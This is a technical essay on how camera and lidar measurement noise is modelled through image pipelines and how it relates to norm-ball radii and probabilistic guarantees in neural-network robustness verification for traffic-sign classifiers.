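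HDR mode has the largest effect on a noise model. Many HDR sensors combine a long exposure for dark areas with a short one for bright areas. Suppose the long exposure saturates at 10,000 electrons and the short one lasts a sixteenth as long. Just below saturation, the signal is 100 times the noise. Slightly brighter pixels use the short exposure, which has collected only 625 electrons, so the signal is 25 times the noise. A brighter pixel can therefore be noisier than a darker one, both in relative terms and after processing. Skorka and Romanczyk's review includes measured curves with such steps, and Koren reproduces them as an example of what the three-coefficient model does not yet cover. *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* (Skorka, Ispasoiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that automotive sensors run mostly in HDR mode, although the older noise procedures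 were designed for standard mode, and therefore compares the older photon transfer procedure with one adapted to HDR.

Fisheye lenses deliver less light to the edge of the image, which raises the relative noise there. If a pixel at the centre collects 1,000 electrons and one at the edge collects 500, their relative noise is 3.2% and 4.5% respectively. Brightening the edge in software multiplies signal and noise alike, so a sign at the side of the road stays noisier than one straight ahead. Skorka and Romanczyk include this fall-off in their experiments. They recorded raw video of test charts and extracted the dark signal, random noise, fixed pattern and photon transfer curve.

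The standard gives manufacturers methods and metrics for measuring noise, which IEEE says are meant to make results consistent across the industry. IEEE's description gives no maximum noise level. Imatest writes that the standard helps to establish requirements, but Imatest's list of indicators has no limits either. An engineer could use the tests to measure the traffic-sign camera's noise, but would still have to decide how much noise the classifier must tolerate.

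### Gain and the tone curve

A raw noise figure in electrons becomes a figure in grey levels through the gain and the tone curve. Let *F* be the number of electrons at full scale and *g* the gain. The tone curve *f* takes the value *x* = *gS*/*F*, which runs from 0 to 1, and returns the brightness in the processed image. For small errors, the curve is nearly straight around *x*, so its slope *f′*(*x*) multiplies the noise. This is first-order error propagation:

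σ_out ≈ 255 · *f′*(*x*) · *g*σ/*F* grey levels.

For example, suppose a sensor has *F* = 10,000 electrons, a read noise of 3 electrons and the common tone curve *f*(*x*) = *x*^(1/2.2). By day, a pixel on the sign collects 1,000 electrons at a gain of 1, so *x* is 0.1 and σ is √(1,000 + 3²) = 31.8 electrons, or 0.00318 of *F*. The slope of the tone curve there is 1.60, so the noise in the 8-bit image has a standard deviation of 255 × 1.60 × 0.00318, or about 1.3 grey levels.

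At night the same pixel collects 20 electrons, and the camera raises the gain to 16. Then *x* is 0.032 and σ is √29 = 5.4 electrons, or 0.0086 of full scale after gain. The curve is steeper in dark areas, with a slope of 2.97 here, so the noise comes to about 6.5 grey levels, five times the daytime figure. Rounding to 8 bits introduces an error of 0.3 grey levels, but because its square is added to the square of the noise, both results stay almost the same.

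The same calculation for other signals shows how the noise depends on brightness and gain:

| Signal (electrons) | Gain | Mean grey level | Standard deviation (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 243 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 16 | 53 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16 | 111 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 16 | 230 | 4.7 |

At a fixed gain, the noise after the tone curve varies little between dark and bright pixels. Shot noise grows with the square root of the signal, and this tone curve is close to a square root, so it nearly cancels that growth. A single epsilon could therefore describe shot and read noise fairly well within one daylight frame. It doesn't fit frames taken at different gains, because a sixteen-fold increase in gain raises the noise about fourfold in pixels of equal brightness. Other tone curves would not cancel the growth in shot noise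 so well, and with an HDR sensor the noise can jump within a single frame.

The first-order formula also becomes inaccurate when the noise is large. A night signal three standard deviations below the mean is about 4 electrons, which the tone curve maps to a grey level of 25, and a signal three standard deviations above the mean maps to 70. The true range therefore runs from 28 levels below the mean of 53 to 17 above it, while the formula gives 20 in both directions. Because the tone curve always rises, the engineer can avoid this error by passing the two ends of the range through the curve directly.

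Imatest describes shot noise as close to a normal distribution for means above about 10, but the match is weaker for large deviations. For a mean signal of 20 electrons, a Poisson count reaches 35 or more about 0.15% of the time, against 0.06% for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

Read noise may also change with the gain. *Photographic Noise Performance Measures Based on RAW Files Analysis of Consumer Cameras* describes sensors whose read noise rises with the gain setting, drops when the sensor switches to a high-gain mode, and then rises again. The night figure above assumes that read noise stays at 3 electrons. EMVA requires a separate set of measurements for each gain setting, so a camera that adjusts its gain automatically needs several sets.

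Noise also differs between colour channels in the same crop. On a grey surface, the red pixels of Koren's camera gave 0.43 times the green signal and the blue pixels gave 0.67 times. White balance multiplies the weaker channels until all three match. If the example sensor had the same proportions, a grey patch with 1,000 electrons in green would have 426 in red and 674 in blue. After white balance and the tone curve, the noise would be 1.3 grey levels in green, 1.6 in blue and 2.0 in red.

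### Operations that mix neighbouring pixels

The tone curve treats every pixel separately, but most of the remaining stages combine several pixels. For a stage that computes weighted sums, with the weights in a matrix *A*, the noise changes according to

*C*_out = *A* *C*_in *A*ᵀ.

Here *C* is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each value's error, and its other entries measure how the errors in two values vary together. For raw noise, the off-diagonal entries are zero, and each of the following stages makes some of them nonzero.

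The first step is demosaicing, which estimates the colour values missing at each pixel. A typical colour sensor records one colour per pixel, so in a 64 × 64 area 4,096 values are measured and the other 8,192 are estimated. If the software fills in a missing green value with the average of four neighbours, the estimate's noise has half the standard deviation of a measured value's, and the estimate shares part of its error with each of the four.

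Denoising reduces the variation further, but by different amounts in different parts of the image. Averaging a 3 × 3 block of independent values cuts the noise to a third but also blurs the digits on the sign. Many cameras therefore use a bilateral filter, which Koren explains smooths areas of low contrast and sharpens edges. A noise measurement on an evenly grey patch would understate the noise at the edge of a digit, where the classifier probably gets much of its information. The filter's weights depend on the image, so no single matrix *A* describes it.

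Sharpening increases noise. A mild filter might double the central pixel's value and subtract a quarter of each of its four neighbours. A uniform area keeps its brightness, but noise that is independent between pixels grows by a factor of √(2² + 4 × 0.25²), or about 2.1. The daytime noise of 1.3 grey levels would become 2.7.

If the camera uses JPEG compression, the software splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. In a uniform area, if the noise is independent between pixels, the noise in each pattern's strength has the same standard deviation as the noise in each pixel. With a step of 10, rounding would remove nearly all of the daytime noise, because its standard deviation of 1.3 is far below half a step. Night noise, with a standard deviation of 6.5, would exceed half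 a step in about 44% of the patterns, and each of these would leave a visible ripple across the whole block. In detailed areas, rounding also adds errors that would occur even with a perfect sensor.

The effect of resizing on noise depends on the distance to the sign. If a nearby sign is 128 pixels wide in the camera image, the software can average four pixels into one, which halves independent noise. A distant sign only 32 pixels wide needs enlarging, so most values in the crop are interpolated from neighbouring pixels and have strongly correlated errors. The Airbus runway network that Elboher and colleagues examined takes images shrunk from 224 to 32 pixels. If the software averages each block of 7 × 7 pixels, it reduces independent noise by a factor of seven, so the epsilon for that network should be much smaller than the noise in the camera's full-size image.

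An engineer can check these calculations by recording a still scene many times and measuring how much each value in the final crop varies. This measurement includes the effects of every processing stage, even those the manufacturer does not disclose. However, the result applies only to that scene, light level and gain, because denoising and compression depend on the image. The engineer still needs the raw model to predict noise under conditions that nobody has recorded.

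### A bound for each pixel

The conventional epsilon of 8 grey levels is about six standard deviations of the example camera's daytime noise but only 1.2 standard deviations of its night noise. A budget of four standard deviations of the night noise would be 26 grey levels. That is 20 standard deviations of the daytime noise, so the network would have to withstand changes far larger than the noise ever causes by day.

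A separate bound for each value in the crop, ε_i = *k*σ_i, matches the noise better, where *k* is the same for all values and depends on how often the noise may fall outside the region. To find σ_i, the engineer reverses the tone curve and the gain to estimate how many electrons produced the recorded value, applies the noise model, and converts the result back through the gain and tone curve. This requires the gain as well as the recorded grey level, because a grey level of 53 means 20 electrons and a standard deviation of 6.5 grey levels at a gain of 16, but 320 electrons and a standard deviation of 1.4 at a gain of 1. The vehicle therefore has to store the gain with every frame and, for an HDR sensor, which exposure supplied each pixel.

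The recorded value already contains noise, which affects the bound in two ways. First, a dark pixel that happens to read too low gives a wrong estimate of its electron count, so the engineer should average over similar neighbours or assume a range of signals. Second, the right scale depends on what the region should contain. If it should contain the noise-free image, the scale is σ_i. If it should contain the next frame of the same scene, both frames have independent noise, so the scale is the standard deviation of their difference, which is √2 times as large (1.8 grey levels by day and 9.2 at night). The photon transfer method divides the variance of the difference between two frames by two for the same reason.

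Bound propagation can use such a region unchanged, because its input intervals may have different widths. Basic randomised smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every value, so the engineer would first have to rescale the inputs by fixed factors.

Separate intervals still leave out the relations between neighbouring values. When software enlarges a 32 × 32 area of the sensor to the 64 × 64 crop, 1,024 raw readings determine all 12,288 input values. The intervals let each of those values vary independently, so the region includes many images that the camera cannot produce. The engineer could instead set the intervals on the raw readings and treat demosaicing, the tone curve and resizing as extra layers at the front of the network. This is simplest when demosaicing and resizing use fixed weights. A bilateral filter or JPEG compression would be much harder to include, because the effect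 of each depends on the image and verification tools would have to bound that variation.

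## Does a norm ball contain the noise that was measured?

A norm ball contains random camera noise only with a certain probability. Engineers usually model the noise as Gaussian, and a Gaussian error can be arbitrarily large, so no finite radius covers all of it. An 8-bit image limits every value to between 0 and 255, but a ball that covers that range contains every possible image. A radius derived from noise therefore needs an exceedance probability, the chance that a real disturbance falls outside the budget. Papers on certification often omit this step. For example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) mentions sensor noise as a reason to prove robustness in a norm ball, then adopts the L-infinity norm because other verification research uses it.

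### The length of the noise

Suppose that the errors in the *n* values of an image are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation σ. The squared L2 norm of the noise is the sum of the *n* squared errors. Each squared error has a mean of σ² and a variance of 2σ⁴, so the sum has a mean of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(2*n*). For the traffic-sign crop, with *n* = 12,288, that spread is only 1.3% of the mean. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, which gives

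‖*z*‖₂ ≈ σ√*n*, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2.

The example camera's daytime noise of 1.3 grey levels gives a noise vector of length 1.3 × 110.9 = 144 grey levels, or 0.57 on the 0-to-1 scale. This length has a standard deviation of only 0.9 grey levels, so nearly all noisy crops lie in a thin shell centred on the noise-free image. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 would therefore exclude practically every daytime crop, while one of radius 0.6 would contain practically all of them.

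At night, σ is 6.5 grey levels and the length of the noise is 2.83. Cohen and colleagues report results for L2 radii up to 3.0, and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) uses radii from 0.5 to 4.5. In the usual steps of 0.5, the smallest radius that would contain the night noise is 3.0.

Randomised smoothing can hardly certify such a radius on this crop. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius is at most 3.81 times the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, but the length of the camera noise is 111 times its own standard deviation. The smoothing noise would therefore need a standard deviation at least 29 times that of the camera noise. Smoothing noise of that size, at least 38 grey levels by day and 189 by night, would obscure the sign.

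### The largest error in a crop

The L-infinity norm depends on the single largest error. One Gaussian value is off by more than *k*σ with probability 2(1 − Φ(*k*)), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For *n* independent values,

P(‖*z*‖∞ > *k*σ) = 1 − (2Φ(*k*) − 1)^*n* ≈ 2*n*(1 − Φ(*k*)),

where the approximation holds if the result is small. With 12,288 values, about one per crop exceeds 3.9σ, or 5 grey levels by day. Reducing the chance that any value exceeds the limit to one in a million per crop takes 6.5σ, or 8.4 grey levels.

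The same calculation for a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values, shows the effect of input size:

| Input and light | σ (grey levels) | L2 length (0-to-1 scale) | Limit that about one value per image exceeds (grey levels) | Limit exceeded in one image per million (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64, day | 1.3 | 0.57 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 64 × 64, night | 6.5 | 2.83 | 26 | 42 |
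| 224 × 224, day | 1.3 | 1.98 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 224 × 224, night | 6.5 | 9.89 | 29 | 45 |

The larger image needs an L2 radius 3.5 times as large but an L-infinity radius only 6% larger. An L2 radius is therefore a poor measure of noise tolerance unless the input size is known. Cohen and colleagues certified an L2 radius of 0.5 on about half of their ImageNet photographs. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this camera's daytime noise would require a radius four times as large.

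The conventional epsilon of 8/255 happens to be close to the daytime figure. About nine daytime crops in a million contain an error of more than 8 grey levels, or roughly one an hour if the camera supplies 30 crops a second. At night, about 2,700 of the 12,288 values in every crop are off by more than 8 grey levels.

A stricter target changes the daytime radius only a little. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), a method for checking the outputs of aircraft networks, cites guidance that accepts a probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for extremely improbable failures. If the same limit applied to noise leaving the ball, 30 crops a second would allow a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per crop, and the radius would be 8.9σ, or 11.5 grey levels. Exceedances would be a hundred million times rarer, but the radius would grow by only three grey levels because the normal distribution falls steeply.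 This result depends on the assumption that camera noise follows a normal distribution nine standard deviations from the mean, far beyond what test frames can confirm.

### Where the normal tail fails

The night radius of 42 grey levels is wrong even if the sensor follows its noise model exactly, because the tone curve enlarges errors towards black more than errors towards white. An engineer can check the radius by passing Poisson-distributed electrons and Gaussian read noise through the curve. A value with a mean of 53 then falls more than 42 grey levels below the mean with a probability of about 0.00005, which gives an average of 0.6 such falls in a uniform crop of 12,288 values. Nearly half of the night crops would therefore be outside the norm ball, whereas the Gaussian formula gives a probability of one in a million.

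To reach one crop in a million, the interval for each value would have to run from 0 to about 87, which is 53 grey levels below the mean and 34 above. A tone curve with a gentler slope near black would need a smaller margin below the mean. By day, when the pixel collects 1,000 electrons, the same check still gives about one crop in a million.

Correlation between neighbouring values has less effect on the L-infinity radius. The chance that at least one error exceeds a limit is at most *n* times the chance for a single error, whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose enlarging a distant sign copies each of 1,024 raw readings into 12 values of the crop. If σ stays the same, the daytime one-in-a-million radius falls only from 8.4 to 7.9 grey levels. The typical L2 length stays at 144, but its standard deviation rises from 0.9 to about 3.2.

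### The recorded image is noisy too

All these radii are distances from a noise-free image, but in practice the reference input is a recording with its own noise. The difference between it and a new capture of the same scene therefore has a standard deviation of √2σ in each value.

By day, the L2 distance between two captures is therefore 0.80, and the one-in-a-million L-infinity radius is 12 grey levels. With a fixed epsilon of 8/255, about 15% of new captures fall outside a ball centred on a recorded image, compared with nine crops in a million for a ball centred on the noise-free image.

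The appropriate radius depends on how the engineer uses the certificate. If the vehicle computes a certificate for the current frame, the certified ball only needs to contain the noise-free image. The network then gives the recorded image the same class as it would give a perfect camera's image. Computing certificates is too slow for that today, so engineers compute them in advance on test images. These certificates need the larger radius because the vehicle then receives new captures.

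For a staged scene, the engineer can reduce the problem by averaging several captures. The difference between the average of *m* captures and a new capture has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/*m*), or 1.03σ for *m* = 16. Averaging is harder on the road, where a moving vehicle's camera records the sign from each position only once.

### What else the ball contains

A ball large enough to contain the noise also contains many images that the noise almost never produces. A Gaussian noise vector is long because it has a small component in each of *n* directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, it typically moves the image by only σ.

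Brightening the whole crop is one such direction. The average of 12,288 independent daytime errors has a standard deviation of 0.012 grey levels, so noise almost never brightens the crop by 0.1. Yet the L-infinity ball of radius 8.4 includes a crop in which every value is 8.4 higher, and another in which the strokes of an 8 appear faintly over a 3. The corners of the ball, where the fast gradient sign method places its adversarial examples, are about 930 grey levels from the centre in L2 distance, compared with 144 for typical noise. To reach a particular corner, the noise would have to be 720 standard deviations from the centre in that direction.

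Suppose a linear classifier's margin, the score of the right class minus that of a rival, is a weighted sum of the 12,288 values, with weights of equal size but different signs. An attacker can choose changes whose effects all add up, while the effects of random errors mostly cancel. If the margin is ten times its standard deviation under noise, the noise will practically never change the class, but a certificate for the ball of radius 6.5σ would require a margin 72 times as large. Real networks are not linear, so the ratio will differ, but failure to certify a network is weak evidence of how often noise makes it fail.

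Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, found such rare counterexamples in a network with only six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Researchers had specified 500 properties for the network, and 172 of them have counterexamples. For eight of those 172, ten billion random draws from the permitted region produced no counterexample.

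A certified radius can rank two networks in the wrong order. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. One has its nearest counterexample farther away, but counterexamples fill more of its ball. If noise falls at random throughout the ball, that classifier fails more often despite its larger certified radius. In the paper's experiments, however, the radius at which more than a small share of random draws were counterexamples correlated strongly with the radius at which well-known attacks succeeded. A network that resists attacks is therefore likely to tolerate random noise too, but the correlation does not provide an error rate.

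### Bounding the probability of an error

Another approach is to bound the probability that the classifier errs under the measured noise. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose such a requirement for inputs that nobody has manipulated, because they consider worst-case robustness too strong for practical networks. Mangal also co-wrote the 2023 defence of norm-ball certificates, but that paper is about security, so the two positions are compatible.

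Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, adapt the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers already compute. Within the ball, the margin is never below some linear function *A*·*x* + *d*. An ordinary verifier finds the lowest value of this function in the ball, while PROVEN calculates how often the function stays positive under random noise. If the errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, the probability of a positive margin is at least

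1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖*A*‖₂²)),

where μ is the function's value at the reference image and must be positive. The worst-case proof requires μ to be greater than ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If all 12,288 coefficients had the same size, accepting a 0.01% chance of error would allow an ε about 26 times as large for the same linear function.

The gains in practice were much smaller. At 99.99%, the certified radius rose by 79% for a very small digit classifier but by only 11% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, from 0.00189 to 0.00209. Even the larger of these two radii is only about half a grey level. The gains were probably small because the linear function must stay below the margin throughout the ball, so it becomes a looser bound as the ball grows.

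Weng and colleagues also apply the method to Gaussian noise. Their linear bounds hold only inside the ball, so they use a three-sigma rule meant to keep 99.7% of the noise there. The rule does this for a single value, but the 784 independent values of a digit image all fall within three standard deviations only 12% of the time, and those of the traffic-sign crop practically never do. Keeping 99.7% of whole crops inside would take about 5.2 standard deviations.

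Two newer methods compute tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases:

- Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split according to whether a chosen neuron is active, bound the probability of each case, and add the results. For ReLU networks, whose neurons output either zero or their input, they prove that the method always reaches the right answer eventually. In practice, they estimate the probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. With a limit of 120 seconds, the better of their two versions reached a verdict on 33% to 100% of the problems for each CIFAR-10 convolutional network. The question in most tests was whether the network is right with a probability of at least 95%. A classifier that just meets this threshold could err 1.5 times a second at 30 crops a second.
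- Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, prove each box safe or unsafe where they can, and add up the boxes' probabilities. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, this took 47 seconds and placed the probability of a safe output between 98.5% and 100%. For one test of a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the range was still 65 percentage points wide. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can grow out of control as inputs are added, so a crop with 12,288 values is far out of reach.

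Both methods still begin with a bounded region when the noise is Gaussian. Wang and Tsiotras use a set that contains the noise with a chosen probability, and Li, Chen and colleagues suggest making that probability higher than 99.999%. The small probability that the noise falls outside the set belongs in the final error bound.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to tighten the linear bounds themselves, and its guarantee is also probabilistic. It is meant for networks on which exact worst-case methods either don't finish or return bounds too loose to be useful.

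### Sampling the noise directly

Sampling methods need no bounds on the network's internal calculations. Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, draws independent inputs, runs the network on each, and tests whether the share of errors is below a chosen threshold. The user sets the tolerance around that threshold and the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. The number of runs grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. For a threshold of 10% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the simplest method would take more than 55 million runs, so PROVERO uses a series of tests that needs fewer.

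Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of rare errors in stages. They typically draw 10,000 inputs, keep the tenth that come closest to causing an error, and copy these to restore the original number. They then move each copy at random, without letting it get further from an error than the furthest input they kept. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so ten rounds reach an event with a probability of one in ten billion. On the collision network, the method found counterexamples for all 172 properties that have them, usually in about three seconds per property. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method reports zero, but this is a statistical conclusion and doesn't prove that there are no errors.

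An engineer could use either method with the measured noise of a vehicle camera. A simulation would draw electron counts from the raw noise model and pass them through the image pipeline, the crop and the classifier. It could run bilateral filtering and JPEG compression as ordinary program steps, although both are hard to include in a proof.

The published experiments mostly use simpler noise. Webb and colleagues draw uniformly from the permitted region, and Katz and colleagues define probabilistic robustness with uniform draws from an L-infinity ball. In a ball of radius 8.4 grey levels, uniform errors have a standard deviation of 4.9, nearly four times that of the example camera's daytime noise. A low error rate in such a test is encouraging, but the error rate under camera noise may differ.

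The noisy reference image is also a problem for probabilistic methods. Weng and colleagues centre the noise on the recorded image, and Wang and Tsiotras add zero-mean noise to it. When the reference is a camera recording, it already contains noise, and these methods add more. New captures are instead centred on the noise-free image, so an engineer should estimate that image first or average the result over several plausible versions of it.

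### When a worst-case region is better

The guarantees depend on different knowledge of the noise:

| Method | What it claims | What it assumes about the noise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case certificate | No image in the region changes the class | Nothing for the proof, but an exceedance probability to link it to the camera | Fails on patterns that noise almost never produces |
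| PROVEN (Weng and colleagues) | The error probability is below a bound | Independent bounded errors, or Gaussian errors with known covariance | Small gains on deep networks |
| Splitting into cases (Wang and Tsiotras; Li, Chen and colleagues) | The error probability is below a threshold or within a range | A fully specified distribution, Gaussian in the tests | Loose thresholds or few inputs |
| Sampling (Baluta and colleagues; Webb and colleagues) | The error probability is below a threshold, as a statistical result | A simulator that draws realistic noise | Many runs for rare errors, and no proof that errors are absent |

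A worst-case certificate turns an exceedance probability directly into an error bound. If the network keeps its class throughout a region *B* around the noise-free image, then

P(class changes) ≤ P(image falls outside *B*).

The right-hand side is all the engineer has to know about the noise. It doesn't matter how the errors are distributed within the region or how they depend on each other.

This is valuable when the noise model omits something. Suppose a readout fault raises one colour in a row of 64 pixels by 2 grey levels. Under a model with independent daytime errors, the average of 64 values has a standard deviation of 0.16, so a simulation would never draw such a 12-sigma row, but the faulty camera produces one in every frame. A probabilistic guarantee from the independent model would not cover that camera, but an L-infinity ball of radius 8.4 includes the shifted row and leaves room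 for most of the random noise. The same applies if the noise pattern changes as the camera ages or warms up, provided the noise stays inside the ball. Webb and colleagues consider their approach less suitable where an effective attacker chooses the input, because a single counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

The worst-case approach still depends on the tails of the noise. If the engineer knew only the standard deviation σ, the strongest general limit would be Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error beyond *k*σ by 1/*k*². With this bound applied to each of the 12,288 values in a crop, the engineer would need a radius of about 110,000σ to limit the chance of any error exceeding it to one in a million per crop. That is far more than the range of an 8-bit image. The engineer therefore needs some model of the rare errors, but a worst-case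 region requires only their size, while a probabilistic guarantee also requires their pattern.

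## How is lidar error measured, and what shape of region does it give?

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so its errors are measured in metres and degrees instead of grey levels. Engineers measure these errors by scanning targets of known distance, angle and reflectivity. For a single point, range and direction errors give a region aligned with the beam, long and thin near the sensor and wide and flat far away. Some beams return no echo, or an echo from the wrong surface, and a region of small displacements doesn't cover those errors.

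### How a lidar forms a point

If a pulse takes a time τ to reach a surface and return, the range is *d* = *c*τ/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A range error of 1 cm corresponds to a timing error of 67 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The sensor combines the range with the direction of the beam, a unit vector **ω**, and reports the point **p** = *d***ω**. A spinning lidar reads the direction from an encoder on its axis, while other types steer the beam with tiny mirrors. The points from one scan form a point cloud. Timing errors move a point along its beam, and direction errors move it sideways.

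### Precision and accuracy

Precision is the spread of repeated readings of one target, and accuracy is how close the readings are to the true distance. If a lidar measures the distance to a wall 10 metres away as 10.04, 10.05 and 10.06 metres, its readings are precise to about a centimetre but are on average five centimetres too long.

Data sheets often give precision. The specification table in *Thermo-LIO* (2026), for example, lists a random ranging error below 2 cm at 20 metres. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) points out that manufacturers measure ranging performance in different ways, which makes such figures hard to compare. The figures may also be too low. *ICET Online Accuracy Characterization for Geometry-Based Laser Scan Matching* (2023) cites earlier measurements in which the real spread exceeded the specification, presumably because the specification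 left out the effect of rough surfaces.

Measuring precision requires only a stationary lidar and a stationary scene. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, followed individual beams through existing recordings from two spinning lidars. Thirty readings of a flat wall from an Ouster OS1 had a standard deviation of 2 cm. A researcher was holding the sensor, so hand movement may account for some of that spread. Fifty readings from a Velodyne VLP-16 on a parked van had a standard deviation of 1.3 cm on a dense hedge and 0.8 cm on a retroreflective sign. *Calibration of Planar Reflectors Reshaping LiDAR's Field of View* reports 1.8 cm for a Livox Mid-40 on a flat target.

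Measuring a lidar's accuracy requires a second instrument that measures the true distance. Haider, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model*, used a laser distance meter to test a Blickfeld Cube 1, a lidar with moving micro-mirrors. The team included Blickfeld staff. There was no accepted automotive standard, so they followed ASTM E3125-17, which was written for surveying scanners. The sensor's error stayed within the manufacturer's limit of 20 mm in every test. The team attributes 5.4 mm of error to the sensor itself, and the error rose to 14.2 mm for a car 20 metres away in daylight.

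These errors apply to the centre of a target, which the software calculates from at least 100 points on a plate or 300 on a sphere. If each of 100 points had an independent error of 10 cm, their average would be off by about 1 cm. A lidar could therefore pass the test even if its individual points were much too noisy for a 2 cm budget.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

The angle at which a beam meets a surface can bias the range. A laser beam widens with distance, so on a slanted surface one edge of the spot is nearer to the sensor than the other. *FAST-LIVO2* (2024) gives the difference in range between the two edges as

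δ*d* = *d* [cos φ / cos(θ + φ) − cos φ / cos(θ − φ)],

where φ is the angle between the beam and the surface's perpendicular, and θ is the beam's half-angle. For a half-angle of 0.085 degrees at 10 metres, the difference is 3 cm at φ = 45 degrees and 17 cm at 80 degrees. A roof-mounted lidar 1.8 metres above the ground meets the road 10 metres ahead at about 80 degrees, so such angles are common in driving.

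Laconte, Deschênes and colleagues (2018), in *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling*, measured the resulting bias in three lidars. They mounted a rotating wooden board on a rail and measured its true position with an interferometer accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. They recorded for 45 seconds at each of 96 combinations of distance and angle, up to 10 metres and 85 degrees. At the steepest angles, the bias of one lidar, the Sick LMS151, exceeded 20 cm. That is ten times typical range noise, and averaging more readings would not reduce it.

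The bias always made the surface appear too close in these tests, though Laconte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the target seemed to move away. The bias was smaller and steadier for the Velodyne HDL-32E than for the other two sensors, so an engineer has to measure the bias of the sensor model used in the vehicle. Subtracting the predicted bias, as Laconte and colleagues did to improve their maps, would leave a smaller error for the budget to cover.

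Reflectivity can also bias the range. If the detector records the moment an echo crosses a fixed threshold, it registers a strong echo sooner than a weak one, so a white panel appears nearer than a black one at the same distance. Scanning panels of known reflectivity can reveal this bias. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) describes scanning a panel with a VLP-16 at different distances and angles. The panel has strips that reflect 4.3%, 20%, 53% and 90% of the light. The scans were used to measure echo strength, but the same set-up could test range bias if each position had a reference distance.

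A lidar's calibration changes with temperature and age. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) tracked how the measured distance to a wall 1.45 metres away drifted as the sensor warmed up from 27 °C. The researchers could not access the internal temperature, so they could not relate the drift to specific temperatures. Kettelgerdes (2023) describes a test bench that ages automotive lidars through repeated temperature cycles while recording beam profile, output power, dead pixels and calibration parameters. A budget based only on measurements from a new, warmed-up sensor would omit these changes.

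Each laser in a spinning lidar can also have its own fixed errors. *Observability-Aware Intrinsic and Extrinsic Calibration of LiDAR-IMU Systems* (2022) models a range scale, a range offset and a horizontal angle error for each laser, and estimates them by fitting the points to flat surfaces. A scale error of 0.1% would move that laser's points by 5 cm at 50 metres. The budget has to reflect how these errors vary across the fleet, as with a camera's fixed errors.

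### Mixed, missing and false returns

A lidar beam has width, so it can strike two surfaces at once. The VLP-16's beam is 8 cm wide at 25 metres, according to *ICET*, and part of it may hit a signpost while the rest continues to a wall behind. The sensor may report the distance to either surface or a distance in between. Many lidars let the user choose whether to record the strongest echo or the last one.

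In Rife and Li's recordings, three of thirty readings on one beam aimed at a window came from the glass, and the others came from inside the room. Returns from foliage in the first recording spread over about a metre. In the second recording, two beams through trees gave returns up to 1.5 and 2 metres apart, respectively. A standard deviation describes such readings poorly because they form separate clusters. Some beams also produced no return in some frames.

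Surface reflectivity and sunlight affect how often returns go missing. The lidar in *Thermo-LIO* has a specified range of 450 metres in darkness and 320 metres in bright sun for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. For a surface that reflects 10%, the specified range is 190 metres in both conditions. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* describes a test of such limits in which a person carries a panel of known reflectivity towards the lidar while it records. The test shows where returns start to appear, and an engineer could use the recording to count the missing ones at each distance.

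False returns are echoes from places where there is no solid object. Dust, fog, rain and pulses from other lidars can cause them. An engineer can estimate their rate by scanning a space known to be empty.

However, short recordings give only a loose upper bound on the rate of rare events. If a beam produces no false returns in 50 frames, the true rate could still be about 6% per frame at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent readings with no false returns.

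### Measured parameters and chosen severity levels

Lidar simulations need values for all these errors, and researchers obtain them in different ways. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid robot to swing along monkey bars using a RoboSense E1R lidar. They report identifying the noise parameters from the sensor itself. Their training model uses a range noise of 2 cm and varies each ray's direction within a beam cone of 0.625 degrees.

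The model treats a point as an edge if its range differs from a neighbour's by more than 10 cm. It drops 5% of edge points and mixes another 20% with the background, moving each by up to 70% of the gap. For a bar at 1 metre and a background at 1.5 metres, a mixed point can appear anywhere from 1 to 1.35 metres. The model also drops or corrupts 1% of all returns.

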